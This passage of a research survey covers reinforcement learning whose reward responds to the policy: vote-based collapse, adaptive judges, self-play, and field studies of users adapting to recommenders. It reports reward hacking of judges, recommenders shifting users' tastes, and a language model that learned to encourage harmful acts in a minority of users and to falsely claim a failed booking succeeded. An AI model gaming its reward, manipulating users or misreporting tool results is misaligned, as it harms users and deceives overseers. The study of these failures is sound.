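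Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, the model gives the first with probability p, and samples are rewarded for matching the majority answer among three. The expected reward for the first answer exceeds that for the second by 2p − 1. This is the music example with k = 2, so training raises the probability of whichever answer is already more likely.

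That mechanism would leave different problems with different answers, but in a collapse the model often gives the same answer to everything. Ding adds a shared parameter that shifts all the problems towards one answer, as a general bias in a network might. With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives all of it. As N grows, each problem therefore stays undecided for longer, which gives a small shared bias more time to grow. In simulations with a coupling of 0.1 and an initial preference of 62% for the favoured answer, the transition to a single answer came at about 540 problems.

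Ding also tested the cause directly in a small neural network that learned to compare two sums of three digits. One version subtracted the network's output when the sums were swapped, which cancels any shared bias, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias nearly every run failed. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across the batch prevented the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task.

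Two models can also label each other's answers. In *Co-RL* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model trained this way scored about 22 percentage points higher on a 500-problem maths test than models trained on their own votes. The rewards still depend on policies that are learning, but each model's errors no longer feed directly into its own rewards. Whether such remedies work may depend on the data. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), training with labels from votes on rephrased versions of the questions was stable on one maths dataset but collapsed on another.

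### Judges that learn alongside the policy

A critic that keeps learning can shift the reward in either direction. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) describes a generator trained against such a critic, which is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. All three seeds improved until about step 15 to 20, when they were 16% to 22% better than a reference model. By step 50, one was 25% worse than the reference and the other two were about level with it.

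The critic's ability to separate real from generated data moved in the opposite direction, falling from 0.62 to 0.51 by steps 20 to 25 and then recovering to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. This fits one swing of a cycle between two learners, but 50 steps are too few to show whether the swing repeats.

Rewards and quality can diverge even when the judge is fixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two fixed judges. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint. Updating the judge can help, as *Cooper* (2025) reports, because the policy then has less time to exploit any particular mistake.

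Several projects try to keep the judge able to detect the policy's old tricks as the policy finds new ones. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) draws half of the judge's training examples from all past answers. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also mixes old and new answers, and it trains the judge alone for 20 steps before the policy starts to learn. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds several judge updates per policy update, so that the judge adapts as the policy changes, and caps the judge's rewards.

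A model that both writes and judges solutions can make its own judging task easier. *V₁* (2026) describes a loop in which the model earns reward for recognising wrong solutions, and so may learn to write empty ones that are trivial to recognise as wrong.

### Self-play

*Survive or Collapse* (2026), by Pu, Weng and colleagues, trains a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it writes itself. As proposer, the model writes short Python programs, and as solver, it predicts their output. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, so the distribution of problems changes with the solver's policy. The experiment varied whether the solver was rewarded for predicting the true output or for agreement among its own answers. It also varied whether a filter removed programs that crashed or gave different outputs on two runs.

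A second version of the experiment used a tiny artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output:

| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| True output | Off | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

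Without the filter, training in Python failed even with rewards based on true outputs, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output was ambiguous. This failure disappeared in the artificial language, so it came from bad data. Training with agreement rewards failed in both languages. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the training loop, but training with agreement rewards can also collapse on a fixed set of problems, so a run with a frozen proposer would show how much the proposer contributes.

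They also let a fraction of the invalid programs through in Python runs with agreement rewards. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true training accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. At 40%, accuracy on new output-prediction problems collapsed to 0.004, but an average over several kinds of test still looked normal.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports an encouraging self-play result, with more than 250 steps of improvement while three roles learned together. But the most stable voting runs of He and colleagues lasted about four times as long before they collapsed, so 250 steps may be too few to rule out a later collapse.

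*Digital Red Queen* (2026), which does not use policy gradients, gives the clearest count of cycles. In it, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs that fight each other in a simulated computer. Some winners form cycles in which each beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Requiring each new program to face up to ten previous winners instead of one reduced the number of cycles by 77%. In policy-gradient training, Ota and colleagues applied their two penalties to neural networks playing five board games. The networks learned up to four times as efficiently as with earlier methods. The penalties stopped cycles in matching pennies, but the improved efficiency does not show that they also stopped cycles in the board games.

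### Similar curves without a response

A rise followed by a fall also occurs when nothing responds to the policy. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes training models to reason more briefly under a fixed reward rule. Every run that also applied the length penalty to incorrect answers collapsed. When the penalty applied only to correct answers, one run still collapsed, but another with a different initialisation did not.

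A weak learning signal can also look like instability. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy trained only on final outcomes, with a fixed checker, received no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps, and its true score drifted from 0.731 to 0.714.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest four measurements that distinguish some of these cases: the gap between training and held-out reward, the share of prompts whose answers all earn the same reward, entropy together with distance from the reference policy, and gradient norms together with probability ratios. None of them shows whether the environment responds to the policy, because a policy that exploits a fixed judge and one that inflates its own votes can both show rising training reward and falling accuracy.

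Interventions are more informative than observation alone. An engineer can restart from a checkpoint shortly before the decline and freeze the judge, the voting labels or the opponent. If the decline continues unchanged, it did not depend on the frozen component changing in response to the policy. Refreshing the answer generator at every update tests whether delay contributes to the decline, and larger batches test whether sampling noise does. Each change needs several seeds, because a single run may avoid collapse by luck.

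### Accepting only updates that raise the reward

One general safeguard is to test each update before keeping it. *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs the old and new policies the same number of times and keeps the new one only if its average return is at least as high. Two variants also test a mixture of the old and new parameters, which can preserve part of a step that was in a good direction but too large. On eight simulated control tasks, the method reached near-optimal returns up to 1.5 times as fast and reduced the variance of returns by a factor of up to 1.75.

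The guarantee needs many more trials than engineers would normally run. For returns between 0 and B, over T updates and with failure probability δ, it requires

E ≥ B²/(2ε²) · ln(2T/δ).

With B = 10, ε = 0.1, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 53,000 trajectories per policy. An accepted update may still lower the true return by 2ε, or 0.2.

All eight tasks have fixed environments. When the environment responds to the policy, the test result depends on when the trainer measures. In the one-state example from Mandal and colleagues, the first step away from the best policy raises the return under the old rewards but lowers it once the rewards respond to the new policy. A trainer who tests before the response therefore accepts the step, while one who tests afterwards rejects it and keeps the learner at the best policy.

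The choice of reward matters as much as the timing. A trainer who applied this test to the voting reward would accept the updates that lead to collapse, because that reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. To detect the collapse, the test would need some problems with known answers, which the voting method was meant to make unnecessary.

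## Evidence from deployed systems and from users who change

An engineer can freeze a judge model or an opponent, but not the users of a live service. Researchers can instead assign users at random to different policies and compare what they do. Many such experiments measure users' immediate reactions to what a system shows them. The ordinary policy gradient already accounts for these reactions, because they are a fixed consequence of the action. The proofs about performative settings depend on how much users' reactions to the same action change after they have lived with a different policy, which is harder to measure.

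### How strongly ranking steers clicks

For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that rearranged search results before participants saw them. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches, mostly on Google. The extension picked an arrangement at random for each search. Moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added ads or shopping boxes, on searches where Google normally shows them, its clicks fell by 66%.

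Ad position has a similar effect on clicks. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier observational study, which found that an ad in the top slot received 0.0048 more clicks per impression than one in the slot below. This is a 21% increase over the lower slot's average of 0.023.

These numbers measure the effect of an action, here a ranking, and r(s,a) can stay the same throughout. Participants in the browser experiment could not adapt to a new ranking policy, because the extension drew a new arrangement for every search. If a search engine put poor results first for months, people might come to trust the top position less, and the 42% might fall. The experiment did not measure that change, and it did not involve policy gradient training, because the extension chose arrangements at random instead of learning from the results.

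### How Google measured adaptation to ads

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way to isolate the slower change in users' habits from the immediate effect of showing them more ads. Comparing users who see more ads with users who see fewer cannot do this reliably, because the immediate effect is usually much larger than the change in habits and drifts with the season and with other changes to the system.

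The experiment gives one group of users the new system every day for months. Each day, a fresh random sample of other users, who have almost always seen the old system before, gets the new one for that day only. Both groups use the same system on any given day, so a difference in how readily they click on ads must come from what they saw earlier. This difference directly measures how past policy changes people's responses to the same action.

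Hohnhold and colleagues plotted how users responded to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' readiness to click drifted towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and the same rate fitted all ten changes. The navigation app example assumed this kind of delayed response, and the measurements support it for one product and for averages over many users.

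Google's studies usually last about three months. If users closed 2% of the remaining gap between their current and eventual behavior each day, a study of that length would capture 84% of the response, while a two-week test would capture only a quarter.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that relevant ads leading to good pages made users more willing to click on later ads, while poor ads made them less willing. Google acted on this by halving the number of ads in its mobile search over two years. They report that both users and the business benefited, but give no revenue figures. If they are right, the fixed-environment gradient and the full gradient pointed in opposite directions, because another ad earned money while users' attitudes stayed the same but lost money once users had responded.

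Google's engineers chose these changes using statistical models of user behaviour, and the post describes no policy gradient training. The ordinary policy gradient could also have led to this result, but only if each trajectory covered months of a user's searches.

### A feed with effects that outlast it

Some responses may not fade when the policy changes back. In a 2023 field experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

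Switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who had used the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on either measure. Neither switch measurably changed party identification or hostility between parties.

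The accounts that people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts still appear in a feed after the algorithm is turned off. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not, although the same rule produced both.

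This is a problem for the response map, which assumes that the deployed policy alone determines the environment. Rank and colleagues allow the environment to depend on its own past, but in their convergence results the influence of the past fades. A user's list of followed accounts may persist, so someone who estimated sensitivity by switching a policy off might find almost none, even if switching it on had a clear effect.

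However, seven weeks is too short to distinguish a permanent change from a slow one. People had also chosen their original feeds themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment compared two feeds as X supplied them, so it shows how users responded, but not whether a policy gradient learner trained on those responses would have been stable.

Users also adapt deliberately. In a survey after Cen and colleagues' music experiment, nearly half of the participants reported trying to shape their recommendations on the platforms they normally use. Some browsed privately or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. These self-reports suggest that the behaviour is common but do not measure its effect on any recommender.

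### Why a field failure would be hard to recognise

None of these studies reports a policy gradient learner that cycled, diverged or settled at a poor policy because its users changed. Policy gradient methods do run on live services, such as the YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE, but these experiments did not test them. Their effect sizes also do not apply to pricing or traffic, where rivals and other drivers respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* discusses traffic only as an illustration, without measurements.

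A real failure could easily go unrecognised. If a platform has settled at a poor but stable policy, that policy will outperform the alternatives in every test run in the present environment. A year-long cycle looks like seasonal change, and engineers may well step in before it repeats. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a platform can also alter its algorithm during outside researchers' study without telling anyone.

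Randomly assigning users does not capture every response, because some responses affect everyone. Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments on individual users cannot capture how advertisers react. Similarly, two groups of drivers given different advice still share the same tunnel. To measure those shared responses, researchers would have to compare whole cities or time periods, which gives them far fewer independent observations.

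Where each user responds separately, Google's design could estimate k, the quantity that determines stability. Suppose the music service raises genre a's share from 0.5 to 0.6. Listeners who get the new mix for one day still value the two genres equally, but listeners who have had it for months value a above b by 0.1. The learner's gradient has then risen by 0.1 for a 0.1 change in the policy, so k is 1 and the response reinforces the change. If the long-exposed listeners instead valued a below b by 0.1, the response would push the policy back.

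### Learners that gain by changing their users

Once engineers have measured the response, they could use it to follow the full gradient. For Google's ads, this would have served users as well as the company, because irritated users clicked less. But following the full gradient pushes the policy towards any change in users that raises the reward, whether or not the change is good for them.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a minimal test of whether a learner exploits such changes. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs 1/2 now and adds 1 to the next reward, and every step also costs 1/2. The agent does not observe its previous action. If it cooperates with probability p, its average reward is

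p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2.

The full gradient with respect to p is therefore 1/2. With γ = 0, the fixed-environment gradient, which holds the previous action fixed, is −1/2. A learner that follows it ends up always defecting and earns −1/2 per step, while always cooperating would earn 0. By the standard of performative optimality, always defecting is the worst possible policy. Krueger and colleagues count it as a pass because cooperation in their test represents investing in changing the environment, which they want the learner to avoid.

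REINFORCE with γ = 0 passed Krueger and colleagues' test. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often cooperated even though each was still trained only on its present reward, because selection over many steps had favoured learners whose earlier cooperation was paying off. A company that always keeps the version of its recommender with the best quarterly results may be selecting in a similar way, even if each version is trained only to optimise the next click.

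Even without selection, Q-learning with γ = 0 failed in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the present step, but this advantage doesn't show up in the data. The learner usually repeats its last action, so its data mostly pair cooperation with a reward of 0 and defection with −1/2.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to remove the incentive. Several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits another. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most of the tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender, which was a small classifier, not a policy gradient learner. Using context swapping on a real platform would require groups of users who do not influence each other.

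### A recommender that shifts preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used PPO, a common policy gradient method, to train recommenders on simulated users. The simulation made users with certain tastes more predictable and therefore easier to engage. Some recommenders maximised engagement only at the next step, and others over the whole interaction.

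Carroll and colleagues scored users' choices separately against their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole interaction | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
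| Whole interaction, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender obtained 31% more engagement than the short-term one by recommending items that had almost no value when judged by users' initial tastes. The ordinary policy gradient was enough to reinforce this influence because users' tastes changed within each trajectory.

The penalty added the other two scores to the objective with equal weight. This kept users much closer to both reference tastes. It also lowered engagement by 30%, to below that of the unpenalised short-term recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight.

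Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which manipulation would be rewarded, so their results show that it can happen but not how often it would. Because real platforms also cannot observe users' tastes directly, they trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model correctly ranked the penalised long-term recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the worse recommender's total score, giving 8.91 when the true total was 6.33.

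### Language models trained on user feedback

Training can reward manipulation even if users' tastes never change. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used repeated rounds of KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples and is not a policy gradient method.

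In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and encourage them, while treating the others appropriately. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two of these users on average, and 13% of such samples would include none. Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this model from the original. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user's knowledge, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

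The same simulator supplied the ratings in every round, so the simulated users did not adapt to the model during training. The manipulation came from a flawed reward in a fixed environment. With interactions of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than training with one or two steps. Williams and colleagues attribute the instability to their optimisation method, and user adaptation between rounds cannot explain it.

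Safeguards only partly helped. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Removing conversations that a judge model rated harmful often worked better, but with this filtering, the model in the booking setting tried to talk users out of the trip instead of lying.

### Whether a learner should use its influence

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a dispute over whether to welcome a model's influence as a possible source of benefit or try to counteract it. It reports that the philosopher Khosrowi objects to both views, because welcoming the influence can let values undermine the model's credibility and counteracting it can give up real benefits.

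Their medical examples show why the objective matters. A hospital that predicts a patient will soon return can arrange extra care that prevents the return. But a prediction of death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient may die as a result. The model then looks accurate, and retraining on the outcome would reinforce the prediction. A method that followed the full gradient of accuracy could favour such predictions too. If the reward were survival, the full gradient would penalise predictions that led to these deaths.

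Those who want to use the response can argue that ignoring it gives up return, can make learning unstable, and still changes users. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-term recommender also pulled tastes towards one region, though less strongly. The music service also ended up with a single genre while following the fixed-environment gradient. Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that a learner with no incentive to change people may still change them by accident.

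Their opponents can reply that the learner at least does not optimise accidental influence. A learner that gains from influence tends to find the changes that raise the measured reward most, and Williams and colleagues' results suggest that these can be harmful and hard to detect. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the reward still measures what is good for users after they have changed. Ad clicks at Google did this reasonably well because users could ignore ads they disliked. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, engagement was a poor measure because the recommender could raise it by changing what users wanted.

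A penalty on influence is a possible compromise, but it must affect the learner's gradient. If the learner treats users' tastes as fixed, a penalty that depends only on those tastes has zero gradient. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by scoring the chosen items against reference tastes, so the penalty can change even a short-term recommender's choices.

The penalty must also be strong enough. In the music example with k = 1, the return per step is 1/2 + (θ − 1/2)². Suppose the service follows the full gradient and subtracts a penalty of ν(θ − 1/2)² for moving listeners away from their original tastes. The service stays at the original mix for any ν above 1, but for any ν below 1 the penalty only slows the move to a single genre.

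Someone also has to decide which changes count as harmful. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate how tastes would develop naturally, but random recommendations influence people too. Their penalty would also discourage changes that users might welcome, such as growing to like an unfamiliar kind of music.
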